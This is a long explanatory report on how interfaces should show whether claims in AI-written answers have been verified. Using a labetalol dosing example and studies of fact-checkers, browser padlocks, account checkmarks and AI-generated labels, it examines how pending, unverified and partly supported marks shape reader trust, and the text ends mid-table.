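# Showing users whether an AI answer has been verified: how pending, unverified and partly checked labels affect trust

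## What a verification status tells a reader, and what trusting it well means

Chatbots and AI search engines write fluent answers that sometimes contain false statements, and some of the organisations that offer them now show readers which parts have been checked. A claim's verification status is what is known about whether a person or program, called the checker, has checked it, and with what result. An interface shows that status with a status mark, which may be a word, icon, colour or link.

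A status is easy to understand when the checker has found that the evidence supports the claim or contradicts it. Many claims fall in between. The check may not have started, may still be running, may have covered only part of the sentence, or may have been inconclusive. These intermediate states, with labels such as "pending", "unverified" and "partly supported", are the hard part of the design because readers can easily mistake any of them for a mild yes or a mild no.

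Suppose a reader asks an AI system about labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The system opens a drug reference, writes an answer with ten claims, and passes the claims to a checker.

| Claims | Content | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | What the drug treats; a starting dose of 100 mg twice daily; that doctors adjust the dose to the patient's response; three side effects | The source supports all six |
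| 7 | Some patients need up to 2,400 mg a day, split into three doses | Partly supported: the source gives the maximum and is silent on the split |
| 8 | The usual maintenance dose is 1,000–2,000 mg twice daily | Contradicted: the source gives 200–400 mg twice daily |
| 9–10 | The drug is safe with a common painkiller; patients can skip a missed dose | Not yet checked |

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed people one correct and one incorrect chatbot answer about this drug. The doses in the table come from their paper, and the other details are fictional.

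A single "verified" badge over the whole answer would also apply to a maintenance dose that is five times too high, while an "unverified" badge would hide six successful checks. "60% verified" is correct as a count, but it looks like a 60% chance that the answer is right. Ten separate marks would be exact, but readers might not read them all. The claims also differ in importance, since the reader may act on claim 8 tonight and may have asked the question because of claim 9.

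Real answers are similarly mixed, in proportions that depend on the test. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) split 7,491 of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages its summary cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, contradicted or disagreed about 4.1%, and did not address 7.0%. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, asking fourteen models to answer clinical questions and back every claim with a word-for-word quotation from a medical guideline. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Nearly all the rest were partly supported, so an intermediate state can be the most common result under a strict checker.

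### Truth, checking, origin and confidence

A green tick beside claim 2 could mean that the starting dose is 100 mg, that a checker compared the claim with a source, that the text came from a reputable place, or that the model rated its own answer as probably right. Any of these can be true without the others.

A check compares a claim with something else, usually a document, so it can be no more reliable than the document and the comparison. Xu and colleagues found a film that one cited page dated to 2023 and another to 2024, so comparing a claim with those two pages could not settle the year. The comparison can also miss evidence that the document contains. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. For almost half of the claims, the guideline contained the evidence but the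 displayed quotation omitted some of it.

Checkers also pass answers they should not. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, had pharmacists and AI models check a chatbot's answer to a woman who thinks she may be pregnant and takes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can harm a fetus. The pharmacists found 16 claims and rated 13 true and three only "mostly true". Two AI models each found 13 claims and rated every one true. A separate consistency check missed that the answer advised her in one place to stop the drug at once and in another to stop after a positive test. The models date from 2024 and their error rates are out of date, but "all claims true" still covers only the claims that the checker found.

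Provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and how people or programs edited it, is another separate matter. C2PA, a technical standard for attaching such records to media files, lets software test whether a record is well formed, free from tampering and signed by a trusted party. The C2PA explainer states that this involves no judgement on whether the record is true. Citing a good source does not guarantee that the source supports the claim either. Xu and colleagues found that source quality and support for the claims were largely independent, even though the sites that Google's summaries cited scored higher for credibility than the ordinary first-page results (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). The drug reference behind claim 8 may be excellent, but the answer misreports it.

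Confidence is the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, but people can mistake it for a sign that the answer has been checked. In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users about confidence labels. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was correct or that matched its source. One woman took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and said she would then not need to check the answer herself. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this reading is.

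### Trust, reliance and discernment

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with autopilots and other automatic systems, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, in this case a user's belief that an output is correct or a system is dependable, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Reliance is what the user does with the output, such as accepting it, sharing it or taking the dose it recommends. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, a reader may doubt an answer about the drug labetalol but follow it anyway because the pharmacy is closed.

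Many philosophers use "trust" more narrowly, holding that a person can rely on a chair but cannot trust it, because a chair that breaks has betrayed nobody. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes the sense that fits AI interfaces, "predictive trust", as reliance together with a belief that the thing will do its job. The article also notes that trust usually concerns a particular task. A person might trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to mind a child, and might trust an AI system on a drug's side effects but not on its doses.

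*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting right advice. A reader overrelies if they accept the wrong maintenance dose in claim 8, and underrelies if the red mark on that claim leads them to ignore the correct starting dose in claim 2.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how likely the output is to be correct. It would be high for claims 1 to 6, lower for the unsupported half of claim 7 and close to zero for claim 8. For claims 9 and 10, it would match how often the system's claims are usually correct before any check. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes the fact that much research still measures trust with a single overall rating, which cannot show whether trust changes with the system's capability from case to case. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional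 Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires that the system's trustworthiness cause the trust. Someone who believes claims 1 to 6 because the page looks medical has the right level of trust in them by luck, and will also believe claim 8 because of how the page looks.

Discernment is how well a user tells true claims from false ones. A reader who accepts every claim or rejects every claim shows none. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer each, on gardening, mathematics or medicine. On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated correct answers 3.78 on average and incorrect ones 3.63. The researchers had attached high-confidence and low-confidence indicators regardless of whether the answer was correct, so the indicators carried no information about accuracy. They still moved the ratings about as much as correctness did,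 from 3.62 to 3.77.

More trust is a poor goal for a status display. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, calls it "not an intelligent aim" and proposes that people place and refuse trust intelligently. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture, she applies this idea to auditing and says an audit should be linked to trust only if it can also reveal untrustworthiness.

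An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) shows that a display can raise trust without helping people catch errors. The researchers asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI system had apparently extracted from science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, one saw three retrieved passages, and one read an explanation written by a second AI. The explanation group was the fastest and trusted the extracting system most (5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 with the article and 4.3 with the passages). It also accepted 86.5% of the facts, though only about 70% were right. The published averages imply that this group accepted roughly 60% of the wrong facts, against about 26% with the article and 19% with the passages. By the same arithmetic, the passages group rejected about 16% of the right facts, while the explanation group rejected only 2%. The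 researchers had prompted the second AI to justify each fact, right or wrong, so the result applies more to persuasive explanations than to honest checks.

Lowering users' trust in every answer is not a good solution to overreliance, because it risks underreliance. In its experiments, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that higher trust correlated with more overreliance (0.50 to 0.78) and less underreliance (−0.90 to −0.74).

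### How far a mark should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, gives the ideal response to a mark. In words: the chance that the source supports a claim, once the reader has seen the mark, depends on how likely support was beforehand and on how much more often the mark appears on supported claims than on unsupported ones. With S for "the source supports the claim" and M for "the claim carries this mark":

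P(S | M) = P(M | S) × P(S) / [P(M | S) × P(S) + P(M | not S) × P(not S)]

A hypothetical checker marks 95% of supported claims "supported", but also mistakenly marks 30% of unsupported claims that way. If 89% of all claims are supported, as in Google's summaries, a claim with the mark has a 96% chance of being supported. If only 37% are, as with Opus 5's quotations, that chance is 65%. In the first setting, a claim without the mark still has more than a one in three chance of being supported, because supported claims are so much more common. A reader who wants to know whether a claim is true must also allow for errors in the source.

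Under this rule, a "pending" mark should leave the chance that a claim is supported at 89% if the mark is equally common on supported and unsupported claims. That happens when the checker works down the answer from the top and errors are no more common at the bottom. But if awkward claims take longer to check, so that 20% of supported claims and 40% of unsupported ones are still pending when the reader looks, the chance drops to 80% and the mark becomes a weak, unintended warning. By the same logic, a mark on every claim carries no information. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) describes this problem in an AI search system that cites videos, where unsupported claims had the same citation format as supported ones.

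Readers do not know these rates, which are hard to establish. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, ran two automated checkers over 2,000 claims; one found 28.8% unsupported and the other 11.0%. The rates can also change while the mark stays the same. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials that an expert had checked, found that students relied on the "verified" label instead of checking for themselves, and that they based their trust on a tutor they knew. The study warns that such a label can remain in use after checking becomes less careful, for instance when the volume of material grows faster than the time available to verify it.

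### Indicators and warnings

All of this assumes that the reader sees the mark. A passive indicator, such as the padlock that browsers long showed next to a web address, appears beside the content and requires no response. A warning, in the stricter sense, interrupts the user, who must respond before going on.

*Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser, Wei and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of warning in a study of 40 students searching for facts on Google. Half saw a note beside a suspect search result, and half saw a full-page warning after clicking on it. Each student encountered a warning twice. Students went on to the suspect site in 33 of 40 encounters with the note and 18 of 40 with the full page. Thirteen of the 20 students shown the note did not realise they had seen a disinformation warning. Everyone noticed the full page, but seven of those 20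 took it for a virus alert or some other danger and turned back without reading it. A second study, with 238 online participants, found that neither understanding the warning nor fearing harm explained its effect, and the researchers suspected that inconvenience accounted for much of it. An interruption can therefore change whether people rely on a source without helping them judge it better. Of the ten claims about labetalol, only the wrong maintenance dose is an obvious candidate for an interruption.

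### Evidence from three fields

The best evidence on behaviour comes from browser security. Kaiser and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million real browser warnings, which kept users away from malicious sites around 75–90% of the time. Leaving is nearly always the right response to a malicious site, because it can do lasting damage to visitors. But an unverified claim about a medicine may well be true, and a reader who ignores it may miss good advice. Kaiser and colleagues caution that security findings need adapting before anyone applies them to disinformation.

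Research on fact-check labels measures belief more directly. It also found the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some headlines lead people to rate the unmarked ones as more accurate. Most of the experiments, though, used screenshots of social media posts and asked people what they would do. The posts were separate items, often on political subjects where readers already took sides. In an AI answer, right and wrong claims appear in the same paragraph and come from the same source, and most readers have no existing opinion on a question such as the right dose of labetalol.

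Studies of AI interfaces are directly relevant, but many test confidence labels, citations or explanations rather than the result of a check, often in a single short session. Their participants are seldom experts. Raees and Papangelis counted novices as the participants in 20 of their 22 experiments, so there is little evidence about someone like a pharmacist who reads such answers every working day.

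## Defining the states: what was checked, by whom and with what error

The answer about labetalol needed only four states: supported, partly supported, contradicted and not yet checked. But an automated check can leave a claim in at least seven. A designer has to know which of these the system can tell apart, and how often it assigns the wrong one, before choosing any marks.

### How a check produces each state

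In a typical automated check, a program splits the answer into claims, searches for sources, judges whether a source supports each claim, and passes doubtful cases to a person.

After the split, each claim on the list is pending if a check will follow, or not checked if the system has no plan to check it. A claim that the program misses is also unchecked, but the system has no record of it.

The search may turn up nothing relevant, which leaves the state "no evidence found", often because the search is poor. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) replaced the passages retrieved by a search with the correct passages from the test set, and the checkers' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. A leading commercial model judged claims less accurately with the retrieved passages than with none. An agent that searched repeatedly did better than a single search on one dataset,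 but its accuracy stayed far below that achieved with the correct passages.

The check itself can also fail. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) tested an AI system that verifies the fields of application forms, and it counted "reading errors", in which the model could not read or process a file, separately from wrong verdicts. Some models also refuse to give a verdict. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), the small model Llama 3.1 8B refused about 10% of the time, a low rate among the models in that study. Refusals and unreadable files both belong under "check failed", because neither is evidence for or against the claim.

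If the search finds a relevant passage, the judging step can return "supported", "partly supported", "contradicted" or a verdict that the passage does not settle the matter. This step can also be too strict. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), one AI judge tended to label a claim false if it rounded any number, and minor rounding also explained most of a second judge's "false" verdicts. The researchers had deliberately allowed rounding to make the claims sound natural.

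Some systems use two checkers and record "not enough evidence" whenever they disagree. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested this on scientific claims, pairing a large language model with a natural language inference model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The two agreed on only 31–38% of claims, depending on the language model. The combined system therefore answered "not enough evidence" for 64–72% of claims, although that was the right answer for only 50.4%. A status of "checkers disagree" would have been more accurate for many of the extra claims.

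A claim sent to a person for review becomes pending again until that person decides. In the study of funding applications, 76% of the AI's verifications needed no human review, because they were either correct or wrong in a way an evaluator would spot at once, such as a misplaced digit. But the researchers worked this out afterwards, whereas a live system has to predict which verifications need review.

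| State | What has happened | What a patient should do |
|---|---|---|
| Not checked | No check has run and none will | Ask a pharmacist |
| Pending | A check is running or waiting to start | Wait, if the decision can wait |
| Supported | The checker found a source that backs the claim | Use the claim, allowing for checker errors |
| Partly supported | The source backs part of the claim and is silent on the rest | Use the part with support and ask about the rest |
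| Contradicted | The source disagrees with the claim | Do not use the claim; read the source |
| No evidence found | The search ended without a passage that settles the claim | Try another source or ask a pharmacist |
| Check failed | The checker gave no verdict | Run the check again or ask a pharmacist |

### Which states to merge

The word "unverified" could describe four of these states: not checked, pending, no evidence found and check failed. A cautious designer might use it for partly supported claims too. Merging some states is sensible, since seven marks are a lot to learn. A workable rule is to merge two states only if the reader should do the same thing in both.

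Claims 1 to 6 about labetalol are all supported and need only one kind of mark. Claim 8 gives the wrong maintenance dose, so it needs a different mark, preferably with the source's figure beside it, because the reader still needs to know what dose to take.

Claim 7 combines a maximum daily dose, which the source gives, with a three-way split, which the source does not mention. A "partly supported" mark is little help unless the reader can see which part has support. If the program treats the maximum and the split as separate claims, it marks the maximum "supported" and the split "no evidence found", and this answer no longer needs a "partly supported" mark. Other claims are harder to split. If a claim says that a drug is safe for adults and the source studied only adults under 65, the source gives some support to the claim as a whole but does not fully support any part of it.

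Claims 9 and 10 have not been checked yet. Suppose the check on claim 9, about the painkiller, fails because a drug interaction database does not respond, and the search on claim 10, about missed doses, finds nothing in the drug reference. A patient should ask a pharmacist about both, so one mark is enough for both. A nurse with several reference works might query the database again for claim 9 but try a different book for claim 10, and a single mark would hide that difference from her. The system should therefore store all seven states, even if it shows most readers fewer.

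Whether "pending" needs its own mark depends on how long the check will take. If the result will arrive in ten seconds, a patient asking about a dose should wait for it. If a person will check the claim tomorrow but the dose is due tonight, the patient should act as if no check were coming. With a fast checker, the patient needs four marks: supported, contradicted, pending, and one that means "ask a pharmacist".

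### What three existing schemes certify

GitHub (a site for storing and sharing code), PyPI (the main public index of Python software packages) and the social network X all publish definitions of their marks or statuses, which certify quite different things.

| Scheme | Status | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Verified | The change carries a valid cryptographic signature |
| GitHub | Partially verified | The signature is valid, but does not show that the change's author agreed to it |
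| GitHub | Unverified (default setting) | A signature exists, but GitHub could not verify it |
| GitHub | Unverified (strict setting) | GitHub could not verify the signature, or there is none |
| GitHub | No mark (default setting) | There is no signature |
| PyPI | Verified link | The package's owner controlled the web address at the time of upload |
| PyPI | Unverified | PyPI did not verify this detail |
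| X | Helpful | Enough contributors with different viewpoints rated the note helpful |
| X | Needs More Ratings | The ratings do not currently support a verdict |

GitHub's marks concern the origin of a commit, a recorded change to a project's code. The software that records commits lets users enter any name as the author, so a programmer can sign a commit with a private key to show who made it. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* defines "Verified" only by that signature, so a verified commit may still contain a serious bug. "Partially verified" can appear when one person wrote a change and another committed it. The committer's signature is valid, but it does not guarantee that the author consented.

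GitHub shows an unsigned commit with either no mark or an "Unverified" mark, depending on a setting called vigilant mode. GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* advises people to switch it on only if they sign everything they commit. This fits the merging rule, because when someone who always signs appears to have made an unsigned commit, a colleague should ask them about it, just as if the signature had failed. Most other programmers' unsigned commits are ordinary, and GitHub leaves them unmarked by default.

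Once GitHub has verified a signature, it keeps the "Verified" mark and does not check again, even if the key expires or its owner revokes it, for instance after a theft. The mark therefore shows only that the signature passed on the date of the check, which readers can see by hovering over the mark.

PyPI checks a web address once, and its *Project Metadata* warns that the address can later change hands or content and still display as verified. The "unverified" label mostly means "not checked", and whether PyPI can check a link depends partly on how the developer published the package. PyPI can confirm a project's GitHub links if the package came through GitHub's publishing service, but it currently verifies no Google-specific links for packages that came through Google Cloud. PyPI also compares an author's email address with the verified public addresses of the project's accounts. It labels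 the address only if it finds a match, so an address that failed to match looks the same as one that PyPI never compared.

An earlier version of PyPI's *Project Metadata* described separate groups for verified and unverified links, with a green tick on the verified ones. The current page lists all the links together and marks those that passed. In July, PyPI (2026) announced labels that distinguish its own records, such as release times, from details that a package's maintainer supplied and PyPI verified. The redesign will also show when provenance is missing or has changed.

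Community Notes contributors on X write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate them. X shows a note publicly if enough people "from different points of view" rate it helpful, and says that notes do not represent the company's own viewpoint. According to Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*, raters must also confirm that a note cites good sources and addresses the specific claim. Agreement between people who usually disagree is some evidence that a public note is accurate, but X has not checked the note against a source.

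"Needs More Ratings" covers at least three situations:

- The note is new. *Contributor scores*, a page of X's technical documentation, says that the system computes no status until a note has five ratings.
- Contributors have rated the note but do not agree about it.
- The note was public and then lost its status. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that earned "Helpful" in about three hours. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it down, and after about a day it was back to "Needs More Ratings".

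Contributors can see such notes, as Mohammadi et al. (2026) illustrate, but ordinary readers see only a post without a note. The status can also become permanent, because statuses lock after two weeks, according to X's guide as quoted in a note in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024). A note can therefore keep a label that sounds temporary long after its ratings stop counting towards a verdict. The Social Media Lab's dashboard showed that 89.1% of proposed notes were not yet visible on X and might never be.

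### Proof within stated limits

A mathematical proof is the strongest kind of support, and it has clear limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it runs. Anthropic restated the tests' expected outcomes as mathematical properties of the compiled programs, Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed them.

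According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the tested programs exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB. They assume that each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. The proofs do not cover a 65 MB input, a second thread or an untested function, so the status of those cases is still "not checked", despite the library's strong guarantee.

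A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. As Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec*, it cannot confirm that the mathematical model matches the real program, or that the proved statement is what people wanted to know. Anthropic's proofs reduce the risk of a mismatch between model and program because they are about the compiled code itself.

A mismatch with the intended meaning is harder to see. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from Cornish and colleagues' FaithformBench study, in which an AI system had to translate a deliberately false statement into formal language. The statement was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct result is 45. The system's translation specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became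 provable. A "proved" mark on it would be accurate but would not show whether the original algebra was correct. Such mistranslations are common. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, proof software accepted 89.5% of the graduate-level statements an AI agent wrote, but only 60.5% of the agent's statements were faithful to the originals.

### What a "supported" mark is worth

Most claims in an AI answer cannot be proved, and the programs that check them make mistakes. A hypothetical checker might pass 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If 80 of 100 claims are true, it passes 72 true claims and 4 false ones, so about 95% of the claims that pass are true. By Bayes' rule, this share falls when fewer claims are true to begin with, to about 82% if only half are.

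A designer could try to improve this checker in two ways, with very different results:

| Checker | Passed claims that are true, if 80% of all claims are true | The same, if 50% are true |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones | 95% | 82% |
| Passes 100% of true claims and 20% of false ones | 95% | 83% |
| Passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones | 97% | 90% |

Halving the number of false claims a checker passes removes almost half of the errors among marked claims, while having it pass every true claim hardly changes how reliable the mark is. A single accuracy figure for the checker does not show this difference.

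The merging rule applies here too. At 82%, nearly one in five claims marked "supported" is false. Someone about to take a drug should still look up the dose, as they would for an unchecked claim, so the mark is no use to them. A reader curious about a film's release date might reasonably accept that error rate.

Measured error rates vary widely between models. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, three language models working without a second judge handled contradicted claims very differently:

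| Model | Contradicted claims it identified | Contradicted claims it called "supported" | Claims without enough evidence it called "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 80% | 2 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 32 | 65 |
| Mistral | 27% | 57 | 179 |

Mistral gave 236 wrong "supported" verdicts and Qwen3 gave 37, but users would see the same green tick from either. For all three models, most of the wrong verdicts were on claims that the evidence did not settle. Qwen3 was more reliable partly because it answered "not enough evidence" for 63.9% of claims, when the correct figure was 50.4%. An intermediate state can therefore make the "supported" mark more dependable, but it leaves more claims unsettled.

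These open models are well behind the best of late 2026. Llama 3.1 8B, for which *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* measured 62.7% accuracy, is a small model from 2024. Stronger models probably judge a passage better, but they still depend on the search. AI judges are also still unreliable at some tasks. In a 2026 study of AI-written software specifications, which Tolmach and Klaus also cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

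The error rates are uncertain because the test sets contain mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) looked for wrong labels and ambiguous claims in standard benchmarks by having three AI judges assess the checkers' reasoning. The researchers reviewed by hand the cases where all three judges approved the reasoning, and found that some apparent checker errors were mistakes or ambiguities in the benchmark. Published rates are also measured on other people's claims, so a company that wants to know how reliable its own mark is needs experts to label a sample of claims from its own answers, including claims the checker passed, and to count how many of the passed claims are false.

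## Keeping a passed check from being read as a general guarantee

A patient who sees "supported" beside the starting dose of labetalol may conclude that the dose is safe for her. The checker has established only that a drug reference gives that dose. If she has asthma, she should generally not take labetalol at all. A more accurate checker would not prevent this mistake, because the label is already correct.

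The best-documented misreading of this kind concerns the browser padlock.

### What the padlock certified

The padlock meant that a site used HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic between browser and site so that nobody on the network can read or change it. The browser also checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached the site named in the address bar. Neither step shows whether the site's owner is honest, so a fraudster's site can also have a secure connection.

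For some years the browser padlock was a fair hint that a site was honest. Felt, Reeder and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (2016), a study by Google's Chrome team, that valid certificates were once too hard to get for a typical phishing site, which imitates a real site to steal passwords. Then certificates became cheap. TechSpot reports that 14% of the top million sites used HTTPS in 2013, and that by 2023 more than 95% of the pages Chrome loaded on Windows did. Phishers also switched. The slides for *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022), a study of the padlock, quote an industry count from early 2021 in which 82.7% of phishing attacks used certificates.

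If 95% of honest sites and 83% of phishing sites have a padlock, then by Bayes' rule seeing one multiplies the odds that a site is honest by only about 1.15. The two percentages come from different years and count different things, but the padlock had clearly lost most of its value as a sign of honesty, even though its official meaning had not changed. A "supported" mark could lose value in the same way. Support from a web page is decent evidence while most pages are written with care, but it becomes weaker once many pages copy each other's mistakes.

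### What people thought it meant

Von Zezschwitz and colleagues, all Google employees, surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users. Each person saw a picture of an unfamiliar online plant shop whose address bar showed a padlock, a neutral icon or no icon, and judged whether the shop seemed trustworthy. At the end, everyone selected from a list what they thought the padlock meant.

Only 11% chose connection security and nothing else. The other 89% had misconceptions. Most people (59%) correctly expected a secure connection but also expected further protection, such as respect for their privacy, while 30% expected only other kinds of protection.

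People can easily tick too many answers when given a list, but other surveys also found poor understanding. *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* (Carroll, 2023) describes a survey of 463 people in which 63% thought they knew what the padlock meant and 7% gave the correct meaning. Felt and colleagues (2015) found better understanding. They asked 733 people to describe Chrome's green lock in their own words, and 40% mentioned the connection, while only about 3% said that the site itself was trustworthy. But these volunteers had installed a browser extension to give Google feedback, many after reading about it on technology sites, and about nine in ten were men. The researchers treat their figures as an upper limit on what ordinary users understand.

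Many people in the plant shop survey ignored the padlock, and most relied on how the shop looked. When the padlock was present, 44% mentioned it in explaining their judgement, and when it was missing, 23–26% mentioned its absence. Those who mentioned the padlock gave it a lot of weight, and 89% of them would probably have continued with an order, against 63% of those who saw it but did not mention it. Among those who mentioned it, 88% of people who misunderstood the icon found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of people who understood it. These groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if the misunderstanding itself raised trust.

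### Whether they acted on it

People behave differently when nobody asks them to think about trust. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 customers of one bank, mostly students, to do routine online banking in a Harvard classroom. Some used their own accounts and others played a role. The researchers removed the padlock and the "https" from the login page, and all 63 people whose responses they could verify still entered their passwords.

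Next they removed the site-authentication image, a picture chosen by each customer that the bank displayed at login to prove the site was genuine. In its place they put a notice that the feature was under maintenance. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without the image, but 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts logged in anyway.

Seeing a mark may have made some people less careful. In the last test, a full-page browser warning appeared before the login page, and one participant later explained that he had ignored it after seeing the right image. Several companies had encouraged this reasoning by telling customers that the image meant it was safe to enter a password. In an AI answer about labetalol, six green ticks might similarly make readers less likely to heed the red mark on the wrong maintenance dose. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment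 by Ma and colleagues, in which more people clicked on phishing links or gave phishing sites their passwords when HTTPS indicators were shown.

Browser makers had tried to certify something closer to honesty, a company's legal identity. A company pays a certificate authority to confirm that identity and issue an extended validation certificate, and browsers used to display the company's name beside the address. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of that badge on real browsing. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid it from 1% of users and kept it for another 1% as a control group, with millions of browsers in each. The researchers compared how long people stayed on pages, how often they submitted forms, whether they let Chrome fill in their card details, and how many files they downloaded.

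Most of these measures did not change. However, people who saw the badge opened the panel of connection details behind it more often, and visits to one of the 20 most popular sites with such certificates fell slightly when the badge was gone. The researchers also surveyed more than 1,800 people in the US and UK and found no evidence that the badge made them more comfortable logging in.

The field experiment is strong evidence because nobody knew they were being tested, except the few who opened a developer tool that mentioned it. But it covers only one situation, a familiar site that looks normal but lacks its badge. A person who is already suspicious might look for the badge and benefit from it. Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info* acknowledges that no single study proves the badge useless, but concludes from the research as a whole that it does not protect users as intended. Chrome moved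 the badge into the Page Info panel in version 77, in 2019.

People read too much into the padlock and hardly reacted when the badge disappeared. Designers who put ticks on AI answers therefore cannot count on readers to notice when one is missing, and should expect readers who do notice ticks to overestimate what they show.

### Account checkmarks and "AI-generated" labels

A checkmark beside a social media account originally meant that the platform had confirmed who ran it. It didn't mean the posts were accurate, since even a doctor whose identity had been confirmed could be wrong about a dose. In November 2022, Twitter, now X, began giving its blue checkmark to paying subscribers. Within days, an account with a paid checkmark posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Twitter had changed the requirements for the checkmark but kept the symbol, so people who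 remembered the old meaning could be misled by a checkmark that was correct under the new rules. An AI company's "verified" label could mislead users in the same way.

An "AI-generated" label identifies only the text's source, but readers may also take it as a hint that the text is true or false. Three experiments from 2024 measured how readers respond to the label.

| Experiment | Participants | Material | Effect of the label |
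|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 Americans | Messages in favour of four policies, with factual errors corrected | No significant change in persuasion, accuracy ratings or willingness to share |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 British adults | One article on universal basic income | Accuracy rating fell by 0.16 on a five-point scale; support for the policy did not change |
| Lin and Zhang | 433 people in China | Four true and four false health posts | Credibility of true posts fell by 0.21 on a five-point scale; credibility of false posts rose by about 0.71 |

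Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, told some people that an expert AI model had written a policy message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, whatever the label. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so the result is not due to people missing it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a representative sample and placed the label at the end of an article that looked like a BBC news page. The label lowered perceived accuracy, but less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused part of the drop.

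Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, had GPT-4 write all eight posts in the style of the social network Weibo, and put a red label on a random selection for each reader. They expected the label to help readers tell true posts from false ones, but their coefficients imply that it removed readers' ability to do so. Without labels, readers rated true posts 0.84 points more credible than false ones. With labels, they rated the false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

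The three studies conflict less than they seem to. In all three, the label lowered ratings of accurate content slightly or not at all. The large and worrying effect concerns false content, which only Lin and Zhang compared with true content, so the other two studies could not show whether a label makes people worse at spotting false messages. But that effect was measured with four false posts, and Lin and Zhang know of no earlier study that found the same pattern. They suggest that readers examine labelled claims less because they see machines as objective, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and did not test it. Public knowledge of AI has grown a great deal since 2024, so the size of all these effects may have changed.

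Lin and Zhang propose adding a second label which says that nobody has independently verified the information, but they have not tested it.

### Naming the check in the mark

Browser makers tried or considered several remedies for the padlock. The simplest is to replace a general word such as "secure" with the name of the property the browser checked. In November 2015, Felt and colleagues tested seven wordings beside a green lock, each with about 300 Americans. The table gives the results for four.

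| Wording | Felt at least somewhat safe | Thought the site might install malware | Thought someone might steal what they typed | Would leave the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Secure" | 69% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| "https" | 68% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| "Encrypted" | 65% | 22% | 15% | 28% |
| "Safe" | 64% | 24% | 19% | 26% |

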